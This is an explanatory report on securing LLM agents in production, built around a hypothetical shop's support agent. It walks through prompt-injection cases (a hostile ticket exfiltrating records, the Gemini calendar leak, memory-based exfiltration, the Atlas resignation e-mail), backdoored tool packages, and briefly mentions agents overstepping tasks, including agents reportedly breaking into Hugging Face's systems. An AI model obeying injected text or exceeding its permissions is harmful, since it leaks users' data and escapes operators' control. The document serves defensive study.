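# Security, privacy and observability of language-model agents in production (SecMLOps)

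## How a language-model agent runs in production, and how it can be attacked

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment and adding it. In a language-model agent, the model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Companies use agents to write software, search internal documents, manage calendars and answer customers. An agent in production serves real users on live systems, where it can change a database record or move money. Its operator therefore has to decide whose instructions it follows (security), which personal data it may see and pass on (privacy), and how to find out afterwards what it did (observability). SecMLOps, the practice of building security into every stage of developing and running machine-learning systems, now extends to agents.

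### One run of an agent

For example, a shop might run a customer-support agent with four tools: one reads a ticket (a customer's written complaint or question), one looks up a customer's record, one sends e-mail, and one issues refunds of up to 50 dollars. The user, a member of the support staff, asks the agent to deal with ticket 4417, in which a customer complains that a parcel came nine days late.

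*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, and a support agent can work the same way. The agent program first assembles a prompt, which is a list of items. Each item has a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of how much weight the model should give it. The shop's standing instructions go near the top: be courteous, refund the shipping fee when a parcel is more than a week late, never discuss one customer with another. A description of each tool goes beside them, and the staff member's request comes last.

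The program sends this prompt to the model, which can return either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, here the ticket reader and the number 4417. The program, not the model, runs the call. It then appends the request and the text of the ticket to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model.

Once the prompt includes the complaint, the model outputs a call for the customer's record, and the program fetches the record and appends it too. The model then outputs a call to refund the eight-dollar shipping fee, followed by one to e-mail the customer. The run ends when the model produces a plain message to the staff member instead of another tool call. The run includes four tool calls and five queries to the model, each with a longer prompt than the one before, since in Codex the old prompt is an exact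 prefix of the new one. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the prompt nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents it.

The context is all the text the model sees when it chooses its next step. The control flow is the order of the steps and what decides each one. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the control flow in advance, for example by writing code that looks up the record after reading a ticket. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the context, which includes tool results. No line of the shop's code makes a refund follow a lookup. This lets one agent handle complaints that nobody foresaw, but it also means an attacker who gets text into the context can influence the agent's next step.

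### What surrounds the model

Few companies run a large model on their own machines, so the agent program usually sends each prompt over the network to a model provider. The ticket and the customer's record therefore leave the shop's systems again with every query. What the provider keeps depends partly on the agent's design. Codex resends the full conversation each time instead of relying on OpenAI to store it. Bolin says one reason is that some customers have opted for "Zero Data Retention", under which OpenAI stores a customer's decryption key but not the customer's data.

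Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program that offers tools through MCP is called a tool server. The agent's program requests a list of tools from the server and receives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. To use a tool, it sends the name and arguments and gets back text or structured data. Since the version of 28 July 2026, each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's identity, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

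The protocol gives most of the responsibility for security to the host, the application that contains the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host, that a server receives only the information it needs, and that no server should "see into" another. In the shop, the payment server therefore cannot detect that a refund request came from a suspicious ticket. Only the host can connect the two. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the form of user interaction open. Servers must validate inputs and control access. Bolin mentions that the sandbox in Codex, a restricted environment that limits what a program can access, covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, so tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection.

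Every tool server that protects anything of value requires credentials, such as a key or an access token, and the agent can do whatever its credentials permit. A server may offer fewer tools to callers with fewer permissions. If the shop gives its agent a database key with access to the whole customer table, each run can reach every customer's records, even though a ticket usually concerns one customer.

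Many agents also have a memory, meaning text that they carry over from one run to later ones, so malicious instructions that an agent reads once can keep affecting it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, describes an attack on the ChatGPT application for macOS. The application stored instructions from an untrusted document or website in its "Memories" feature. It then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's words.

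The last component is telemetry, which consists of the traces, logs and measurements that a running system sends out for inspection. A trace records one run, and each span within it records and times one step. The run on ticket 4417 could produce a trace with nine spans, five for the queries to the model and four for the tool calls. If the spans hold full text, the logs also contain the customer's complaint and record.

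### How a hostile ticket takes over the run

Suppose a stranger files a ticket that begins with a complaint about a parcel and then, in the tone of an internal notice, requests that recent customers' records be e-mailed to an outside address for an audit. A staff member asks the agent to deal with the ticket. The program fetches it and adds the text to the model's context, which also contains the shop's instructions. The model chooses the next step from that context. If it follows the stranger's request, it outputs a call to fetch the records and then another to e-mail them. Both calls are well formed and the agent's credentials permit them, so the program executes them, and the attacker gets the records without needing a password or a bug in the code.

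This is prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022. In direct injection, the attacker's text arrives in the user's own turn, as when a visitor types it into a public chat window. In indirect injection, it arrives in material that the agent reads while working, such as a ticket, web page or calendar entry. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls the attack a type of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model through the conversation. The hostile ticket is an indirect injection because an honest employee gave the agent its task. If the shop opened the same agent to customers in a chat window, the same words typed there would be a direct injection, and the shop could no longer trust the user's turn.

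The weakness lies in how a model processes text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no separate notions of "data" and "instructions" and only predicts the next token, a small unit of text. Training teaches the model to weigh the role labels in the prompt, but a persuasive passage further down can still outweigh them, so text the agent reads can change its control flow.

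### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen this confusion between data and commands before. Early web applications inserted visitors' input directly into queries written in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. An application might write the SQL for "find the customer whose name is", followed by the visitor's input in quotation marks. A visitor who typed a quotation mark could end the name early and make the database treat the rest of the input as a command, such as one to copy the whole customer table or alter it.

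Prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, stopped this wherever developers used them. The application first sends the query with a gap for the name, and the database works out the query's structure before it receives the input. It then treats the input as a name, whatever characters it contains.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups SQL injection with the buffer overflow, in which an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls a program, and cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's input runs as code on a web page. According to the paper, attempts to recognise malicious input were less successful in each case than a structural change that prevented input from being treated as a command.

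A prepared statement works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell by rule which part of a query is a command and which is a value. English has no such rule. An instruction can be phrased as a question, a quotation, a polite remark or a statement of company policy, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

Even a perfect separator would not solve the whole problem, because a useful agent must sometimes follow instructions in what it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of an agent that learns from a web page how to use a programming interface. Similarly, the agent in the shop should follow the honest customer's request to "please refund my card, not my store account", even though her message is untrusted data, meaning text that someone other than the operator or the authorised user may have written. The paper also notes that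 false data can misdirect an agent without containing any instruction. In the shop, a customer who falsely claims that a parcel was late gets a refund even though the agent follows the shop's policy exactly.

David C writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. These judgements come from people who know the systems well, and OpenAI, as a vendor, has good reason to prefer a different answer. But none of them is a proof, and a future model might process text differently.

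However the matter turns out, David C proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy", the traditional name for a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. A designer should then ask how much damage an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. In the shop's case, the attacker could access every customer record that the database key opens and issue refunds of 50 dollars at a time until somebody noticed. OpenAI similarly compares the agent to a human support worker who can hand out gift cards and refunds and hears misleading stories all day. An employer limits what such a worker can give away, however sensible the worker may be.

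### What the attacker controls, and what can go wrong

A threat model states what a defender wants to protect and what the attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues describe the threat model now usual for agents. The defender wants to protect the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. The operator's instructions are trusted. The user's own request is also trusted, but with some reservation, because a user can paste in a stranger's text. Everything else is untrusted: web pages, files, e-mail, tool results, messages from other agents, and memory. The attacker controls at least one of these untrusted channels, knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep trying with better wording. The attacker cannot alter the model's parameters or the program that enforces the rules.

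*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model itself as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs. It requires the protection to hold even if the model attacks the program that confines it.

An agent can cause three kinds of harm. A wrong action changes something in the world, for example by sending a refund to a thief or deleting a record. Disclosure passes data to someone who has no right to it. Misleading text deceives the reader without changing systems or data, as when the agent gives a customer a false telephone number for the shop. A control that stops one kind of harm may not stop another. For example, a limit on refunds does not prevent the agent from making false statements. Narisetty and colleagues class harmful text as a content failure and harmful action as an authorization failure, and the defences they study address only actions.

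Leaking private data usually requires a combination of tools. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog uses it to argue that risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single tool or server, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. Whether a tool that searches e-mail is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do. The support agent is designed to read customer records, handle tickets from strangers and send e-mail, so it meets all three conditions.

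### The Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw of this kind in Gemini, Google's AI assistant (SiliconANGLE, *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*, 19 January 2026). Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's calendar events to answer questions about the day ahead. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can therefore give Gemini text to read.

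The attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini an ordinary question about the schedule. The Hacker News reports that Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could read the new event. The attack caused all three harms at once: an unwanted event, leaked meetings and a reassuring answer. Gemini could leak the data without an e-mail tool because the shared calendar already provided a channel to the outside.

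According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, each instruction in the attack was one that a user might plausibly have given, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases had little to detect. Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it. Researchers showed that the attack worked on a widely used product from a company with a large security staff, but neither The Hacker News nor SecurityWeek reports that criminals had used it.

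*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke agents in four different ways within about ten days in July. In one case, the weakness was in the program around the model. The firm Manifold Security found that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome accepted forged user clicks from another browser extension, which could use them to make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar.

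### Errors without an attacker

An agent can do damage even when nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions includes honest mistakes, overeager behaviour and misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, as well as prompt injection. An honest mistake, in Anthropic's sense, would be deleting a shared resource after mistaking it for a test copy. The support agent might refund the wrong one of two customers with the same surname or, trying too hard to clear the queue, pay out refunds that nobody had requested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without an outside attacker directing them.

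The choice of controls depends partly on whether the cause is an attack or a mistake. A filter that searches tickets for hostile text will not catch an agent confusing two customers. A cap on refunds works whatever the cause, and Anthropic accordingly gives blocking the action as the remedy for every cause on its list. But a cap does not distinguish a mistaken eight-dollar refund from a correct one. A person or an automated check has to judge the particular case, or at least find the error afterwards and reverse it.

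### Where practitioners disagree

Practitioners broadly agree that an agent needs controls at every stage, from design to daily operation, but they disagree about which matter most. Some focus on the model and its filters, which can interpret what a passage is meant to do, and work to make them recognise and refuse hostile text. Others assume that the model will sometimes fail to do this and rely on fixed rules outside it, which allow or block an action regardless of what the model has read. A third group expects some failures despite any safeguard and focuses on records and monitoring, so that the operator can intervene and repair the damage. Privacy specialists would start by limiting the data an agent holds, which limits what it can leak.

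They disagree on three questions. The first is whether the defences hold against an attacker who knows them, and how much they reduce the useful work an agent does. The second is whether risky actions should be approved by a person or by a classifier, a model trained to sort safe from unsafe. The third is whether records reveal a failure soon enough to matter, and what information the records themselves expose.

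## Building security into every stage of operation (SecMLOps)

An agent keeps changing after its launch. The model provider releases a new version, a colleague rewords the standing instructions, or a payment company updates its tool server. Any of these changes can undo a protection that worked the week before. Some practitioners therefore attach security controls to every stage of the agent's life, name a person responsible for each control, and repeat the checks whenever something changes. They think maintaining the protections matters more than whether a team chooses a better model, stricter rules or closer monitoring.

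### From DevOps to SecMLOps

The discipline began with ordinary software. Developers wanted to release changes often, while operators wanted stability, and many companies kept the two in separate departments. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) traces DevOps, the practice of joining development and operations, to Patrick Debois and the Agile Conference of 2008. DevOps teams automate the path from a code change to the live system, so that every change goes through the same build and tests. DevSecOps adds security checks along that path, because companies had often left them to the end.

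Machine learning needed more than this because a model's behaviour depends on data as well as code. A fraud detector trained on last year's purchases can lose accuracy as shopping habits change, even if its code stays the same. Engineers call this drift. MLOps (machine learning operations) therefore adds retraining, version records for data and models, and monitoring of predictions. It also joins these steps in one pipeline. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on such pipelines, warns that a single misconfiguration can expose credentials.

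Xinrui Zhang and Jason Jaskolka of Carleton University in Canada proposed SecMLOps as the next extension in a paper presented at a conference in December 2022 (Carleton University, *New Publication*, 2023). They defined it as "the explicit consideration and integration of security within the whole MLOps life cycle". Practitioners more often say MLSecOps. Robust Intelligence (2023), a security vendor, credits Eugene Neelou with coining that term in 2017, though the claim comes from a colleague of his. *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) found no widely accepted definition under either name.

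A separate literature on operating agents has since developed. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, call the field AgentOps and argue that older methods miss many agent failures. Conventional monitoring looks for errors and unusual patterns in logs, but an agent can do the wrong thing without producing an error. For example, the agent handling ticket 4417 could refund the wrong customer and still finish its run normally.

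### People, processes and threats

The full framework, which Zhang and colleagues published in *Empirical Software Engineering*, has four components: people, technology, processes, and governance and compliance. The people fill eight roles. A business stakeholder sets security policy, and a solution architect designs the system and analyses threats to it. A data scientist trains the model to withstand attacks, a data engineer protects incoming data, and a software engineer writes secure code. A DevOps engineer automates testing and release, and an MLOps engineer coordinates the technical staff and runs the pipeline. A SecMLOps engineer tests security, monitors the live system and leads the response to incidents.

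Technology covers tools such as encryption, access control and automated scanners. The central requirement for processes is provenance, which means the team must be able to trace every dataset, training run and model to its source and settings so that it can later find where a fault was introduced. Governance and compliance turn outside rules, such as European data-protection law, into internal policies and audits.

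Zhang and colleagues assign threats to stages. During planning, an attacker may poison a dataset or offer a pretrained model with a hidden flaw. During development, an attacker may query the model to learn whether a particular person's data was in the training set. After deployment, an attacker may use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model err. During monitoring, an attacker can shift the incoming data so slowly that the change looks like ordinary drift.

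To find such threats systematically, they use STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. For each component of a system, a team rates how likely each kind is and how much harm it would do. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a pedestrian-detection system for self-driving cars, and rated spoofing and tampering as highly likely at the point where raw images enter. The right-hand column below applies the same categories to the shop's support agent.

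| STRIDE category | Pedestrian detector | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (false identity) | Poisoned images pass as genuine camera data | A stranger words a ticket as an internal notice |
| Tampering (unauthorised change) | Someone alters images or a pretrained model | Someone alters a tool's description or the agent's memory |
| Repudiation (an action nobody can prove) | Changes to the detection process leave no log | Nobody can tell which run issued a refund |
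| Information disclosure | Model details or images leak | Customer records reach an outsider |
| Denial of service | Images stop arriving | A flood of tickets exhausts the budget for model queries |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker gains control of a core process | A ticket's author gains the use of the agent's refund permission |

The categories carry over well, but the roles fit less neatly. A company that rents its model does no training, so the data scientist and the data engineer have little to do. None of the eight role descriptions mentions prompts or tool servers, which also need an owner. Zhang and colleagues write that, for language models, the threat analysis must cover the whole path from user input through the prompt template to the response. They propose filters on prompts and outputs but do not test any.

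### The pedestrian-detection study

Their experiment used CityPersons, a set of street photographs from 27 cities in Germany, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. They compared a detector without defences to one with four: mixing pieces of training images, stopping training early, training on adversarial examples, and distillation, which transfers what one model has learned to another. They measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians the detector fails to detect, averaged over nine settings that allow different numbers of false alarms.

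Zhang and colleagues attacked the detector in three ways. The first was data poisoning, in which they moved a pedestrian's marked position in the training data to another object, such as a tree, with a probability of 10%. The other two attacks altered the images given to the trained detector. The fast gradient sign method changes an image in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error, while DeepFool searches repeatedly for the smallest change that causes a mistake.

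For reasonably large and visible pedestrians, the defences cut the detector's miss rate from 21.7% to 12.8% under poisoning, from 35.6% to 14.9% under the gradient attack, and from 38.4% to 18.1% under DeepFool. When both image attacks ran together, the defences cut the miss rate from 61.4% to 22.8%.

With this protection, the miss rate without any attack rose from 9.9% to 11.4%. Processing an image took 47 milliseconds instead of 39, and security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory. Stronger settings raised the miss rate much more. In a separate comparison of training runs, it settled at 11.3% with no defence, 16.35% with moderate adversarial training and 23.65% when the team doubled the strength of that training.

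Zhang and colleagues also propose releasing a model only if it keeps at least 80% of its normal performance under attacks of a stated strength. If performance means one minus the miss rate, the defended detector kept about 94% of the undefended detector's normal performance under the gradient attack and 91% under DeepFool. The undefended detector kept 71% and 68%, so it would have failed.

These figures show that the four defences work against these attacks on this detector. They are much weaker evidence for the framework, because the experiment did not vary the roles, policies or incident procedures. Two defences applied during training, early stopping and adversarial training, sometimes matched or beat the full combination. The study also tests poisoned data and altered images rather than agents, so none of its models chooses a tool or reads a hostile ticket. The threshold is hard to transfer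 to agents because an engineer can limit an attack on an image to changes of a certain size, but no comparable number separates a mild rewording of a ticket from a drastic one.

### Design: a threat model for every tool

Threat analysis for an agent starts with its tools, because they determine what a misled model can do. For each tool, the designer asks who can write the text it returns, what it can change, where it can send data, and how much more access its credentials give than the task requires.

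In the shop, the designer marks the ticket reader's output as untrusted and notes that the lookup tool's database key gives access to more than the one record a ticket needs. The 50-dollar limit caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so 200 refunds in a night could cost the shop 10,000 dollars. The e-mail tool accepts any address, although the agent normally needs to write only to the customer who filed the ticket.

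Wang and colleagues call it excessive agency when an agent has more autonomy or privileges than its task needs. The designer turns each mismatch into a requirement, such as a key that opens only one record, a daily limit on refunds or a fixed recipient. The designer also has to examine the tools together, because they form Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. Someone has to write these requirements down before program rules can enforce them by checking individual actions.

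### Build: knowing what the agent is made of

The software supply chain is everything a company takes from others to build its product. For an agent, it includes the model, program libraries, tool servers and skills (packaged instructions that teach an agent a task). An inventory lists these components and the company's own prompts, with the exact version, source and approver of each. Pinning a component fixes its version, so new releases aren't installed automatically. A digital signature lets the installer check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

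The postmark-mcp case shows why this matters. Postmark delivers e-mail for other companies' applications. In September 2025, someone unconnected to the company offered a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Postmark, the first 15 versions built trust, and version 1.0.16 secretly blind-copied every e-mail to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms the version and the method. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the change took one line of code and that users were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week.

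If the shop had used this server, the attacker would also have received its apology to the customer on ticket 4417. The attack needed no prompt injection, and the e-mails would leak even if the model chose every step correctly.

Pinning would have protected a company that already used version 1.0.15, but a company that first installed the package after the change would have pinned the backdoored version. The inventory would have helped that second company more, since checking the source would have shown that Postmark had not published the package.

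Even packages from an official source can be malicious. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious releases of Microsoft's own Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the framework. It copied passwords and keys from files and from up to 300 other running processes, tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud services, and sent everything to an outside web address. Developers had no reason to suspect anything because the genuine framework kept working.

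Checking the publisher's name would not have caught the attack, because the attacker had access to the official package. A similar attack on MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents, suggests that checking how a release was built might work better. The attacker published malicious versions of MemTensor's plugin from an account that had issued legitimate ones. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that the malicious npm releases lacked the reference to the source code that the project's normal build process adds. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (Evans and Shorov, 2025) recommends open-source tools for this kind of check, including SLSA, a standard for proving how software was built, and Sigstore, a system for signing it. The paper also points to gaps in the tools available for machine learning.

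Waiting before approving new releases also helps, although how much depends on how quickly somebody notices the attack. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the first malicious release after 31 minutes and removed the second about eight minutes after its upload. A company that waited a day would have installed neither. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version of postmark-mcp to 17 September, and the OSV entry followed on 26 September, so a company would have had to wait nine days to avoid it. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a faster way to approve those.

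Skills need the same treatment, even though they may look like documentation. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied popular skills in a public registry, waited until many people had installed the copies, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of skills was installed 1.7 million times, though the number of separate users may be lower. Removing the skills from the registry did not delete them from machines where they were already installed.

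### Release: what a clean test proves

Before a release, the team attacks its own agent in a test environment. To test the support agent, the team would file hostile tickets and count how often the agent sends records to an outsider or pays an unjustified refund. It should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes, because each affects how the agent responds to hostile text. A tool server can change a tool's description without the shop releasing anything, so the agent program should compare each description with the approved one and stop if they differ.

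Suppose the team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate need not be zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that yields to one hostile ticket in a hundred would still pass the test about one time in twenty. Against such an agent, an attacker who files 100 tickets has a 63% chance that at least one works. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 attempts with no successful attack.

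The attempts also have to be independent. If the team writes ten hostile tickets and makes 30 slight variants of each, the 300 results may provide little more information than ten would, and ten clean attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 26%. Repeated testing causes another problem. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the team reruns the test after each of 20 small changes that do not affect that rate. The chance that at least one run is clean is again 63%, so a team that keeps testing until the agent passes will often release a weak one.

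The main limitation of the bound is that it covers only the kinds of attack the team tried. A real attacker can try others, and may have studied the defences first. The gate is therefore most useful for detecting when a new version is less secure than the old one. If none of 300 attacks succeeded against the old version and 12 succeed against the new one, the release should stop. The team should also test ordinary tickets, since an agent that refuses every request would pass any attack test.

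### Deployment: identities, credentials and sandboxes

Many companies run an agent under a shared service account or an employee's own login. The log then records that the account issued a refund, but not whether a person or an agent did it, and nobody can cut off the agent's access without locking out the account's other users. Each agent should therefore have its own identity, with permissions that match its task. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should not inherit all of the first agent's permissions. Wang and colleagues list this improper transfer of authority among the security failures of multi-agent systems.

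Credentials should also expire quickly. At the start of each run, the shop's program could request a key that opens only the record of the customer on the ticket and expires after a few minutes. A hostile ticket could then make the agent misuse that one record, but not the whole customer table. Short lifetimes also limit the value of stolen keys. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* quotes a warning from the security company CloudSEK that copied credentials can stay usable for weeks or months after a malicious package is gone. It also describes thieves who resell access to AI models through stolen keys, which cost some companies millions of dollars before anybody noticed. A spending limit on the agent's key for the model provider would cap that loss.

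Short-lived keys do little to stop an attacker who can request new ones. Discussing the Microsoft attack with Help Net Security, Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, said that a build system that can ask for new tokens "is itself a credential". He advises companies to install packages from an internal store of approved versions, delete the build environment after each job, set credentials to expire within an hour, and block outgoing connections except to approved addresses. Coder has a commercial interest in some of this advice, but each measure addresses a step that the attack used.

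The shop could apply the same measures to a running agent. It could run the agent in a sandbox that contains no other secrets, has no access to the host machine's files, and can connect only to the model provider, the log collector and the four tool servers. Each tool server needs a separate sandbox, because a malicious server on the same machine could otherwise read the others' keys, as the code in Microsoft's package did.

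Limits on outgoing connections would have stopped the Microsoft stealer from sending out the data it stole, since no company had reason to approve the address it used. They would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because that server needed to connect to the mail service to work, and it stole emails by adding an extra recipient to permitted messages. Only a check on the recipients would have caught this.

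### Operation: revoking access and rolling back

After an operator discovers an attack, the order of the response matters. In the Microsoft case, the security company StepSecurity advised users to isolate affected machines before running Python again, because the malicious code ran each time Python started. It advised them to then rebuild from a clean system. StepSecurity also warned that replacing stored passwords does not cancel access tokens that a cloud service has already issued. A company that changes every password can therefore leave the attacker with access unless it also reviews which systems may request tokens.

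The operator of the support agent would first switch off the tools that send or change anything, then revoke the agent's credentials and preserve its records. The shop could keep serving customers in a reduced mode, with the agent drafting replies and a person sending them. For other models, Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that a company be able to return at once to the last verified version and keep a "safe mode" model ready for emergencies.

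Rolling back an agent is harder than rolling back a program. Its behaviour depends on the model, the prompt, the tool versions and the memory, so the team has to save and restore them as a set. If an attacker has used a ticket to plant an instruction in the memory, restoring only an earlier version of the program leaves that instruction in place. The provider may also have withdrawn the older model. A rollback also does not undo what the agent has already done. The shop can try to recover a refund, but it cannot recall an e-mail the agent has sent.

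### Checking coverage against the OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, released a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes ten risks and names an incident or demonstrated attack for six of them. A team can use the list to check its plan for gaps. The table matches each risk with a control from the stages above and states what that control does not cover.

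| OWASP risk | Main control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | Attack tests before release | Attacks that nobody tried |
| 2. Tool misuse | Threat model for each tool | Harmful use within the permissions |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Separate identity, short-lived credentials | Misuse before the credentials expire |
| 4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Inventory, pinning, proof of origin | Packages already malicious at approval |
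| 5. Unexpected code execution | Sandbox, limits on connections | Leaks through permitted channels |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Saved versions of the memory | Planted text that nobody notices |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Verified identity for each agent | False content from a genuine agent |
| 8. Cascading failures | Spending limits, emergency shutdown | Errors that spread below the limits |
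| 9. Exploitation of human trust | Staff training | Convincing but false explanations |
| 10. Rogue agents | Sandbox, revocation | Harm before anyone intervenes |

The controls cover the ninth risk least, in which an agent's polished explanation persuades an employee to approve a harmful action. Keys and sandboxes don't help because the employee has the authority to approve it. Defending against the first risk, which includes prompt injection, depends on tests that can only sample the possible attacks. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a November 2026 guide, covers much the same range of controls, from identity and the supply chain to protection while the agent is running.

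### The objection that a framework only names controls

Critics can fairly object that a plan with a security control at every stage may still protect nothing, and research on the discipline gives them some support. Calefato and colleagues searched for advice on MLOps security and found 13 sources that met their criteria, 12 of them web articles and one the original SecMLOps paper. From these they compiled 15 risks and 27 recommended practices, and recorded which sources supported each one. Their tally shows how many sources recommend a practice, but not whether it works.

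OWASP's lists also rest largely on expert judgement. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP's newer list for language-model applications gives three-quarters of the weight to expert votes and one quarter to data from more than 7,700 incidents. Prompt injection ranks first although it hardly appears in public incident records. OWASP attributes the scarcity of recorded attacks to filters that companies have already installed. Victims could equally be failing to notice or report the attacks, and the ranking does not show which explanation is right.

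The objection is weaker against controls that a team can test directly. An engineer can present an expired key and see whether the database rejects it, or try to reach an unapproved address from inside the sandbox. The team can add a harmless unapproved package to a build and check that the build fails, or revoke the agent's credentials and time how long the last tool keeps working. None of these results depends on how an attacker words a ticket, so a pass is stronger evidence than a pass in a test of the model's resistance, provided the team repeats the test after each configuration change.

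Roles and governance are harder to defend with evidence. Nobody has compared similar companies with and without the eight roles, and Zhang and colleagues concede that organisations without established pipelines or security expertise may find them overwhelming. Small teams can merge roles, but then the person who writes a change may also approve it. A team of three engineers can largely avoid this by requiring a second person to approve any change to the agent's tools, prompts or credentials, regardless of job title.

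## Making the model and its filters resist hostile text

An expired key is useless whatever text a ticket contains, but key expiry does not separate honest complaints from tricks. A model may be able to, because it interprets the ticket's meaning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore train their models to refuse hostile instructions, and some of them add filters that check outside text before the model acts on it. These defences all depend on recognising an attack.

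### Why the laboratories work on the model

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser and presents it as a reason to keep training the model. An automated attacker put a malicious e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. A rule that allowed e-mail only to colleagues would not have stopped the letter, because the chief executive is a colleague. Stopping it required recognizing that the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

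The same words can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote them and what the user wants. A request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account is ordinary when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a document the agent is summarising. Google DeepMind's security team argues that protecting users requires a model with "some intelligence for how to properly assess the risk of malicious instructions". That judgement also covers situations nobody wrote a rule for. The shop can cap refunds and restrict recipients, but it probably has no rule against telling a customer to throw away a parcel that the shop wants back.

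Improvements to a model also spread quickly. When OpenAI's attacker found a new class of attack, the company trained a new version of the Atlas agent against it and released it to every user. A small company that rents its model gets the same benefit without employing a security researcher. But an attack on a shared model also works in many places at once. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could develop a highly successful attack against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 for less than ten dollars.

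### Spotlighting: marking the untrusted text

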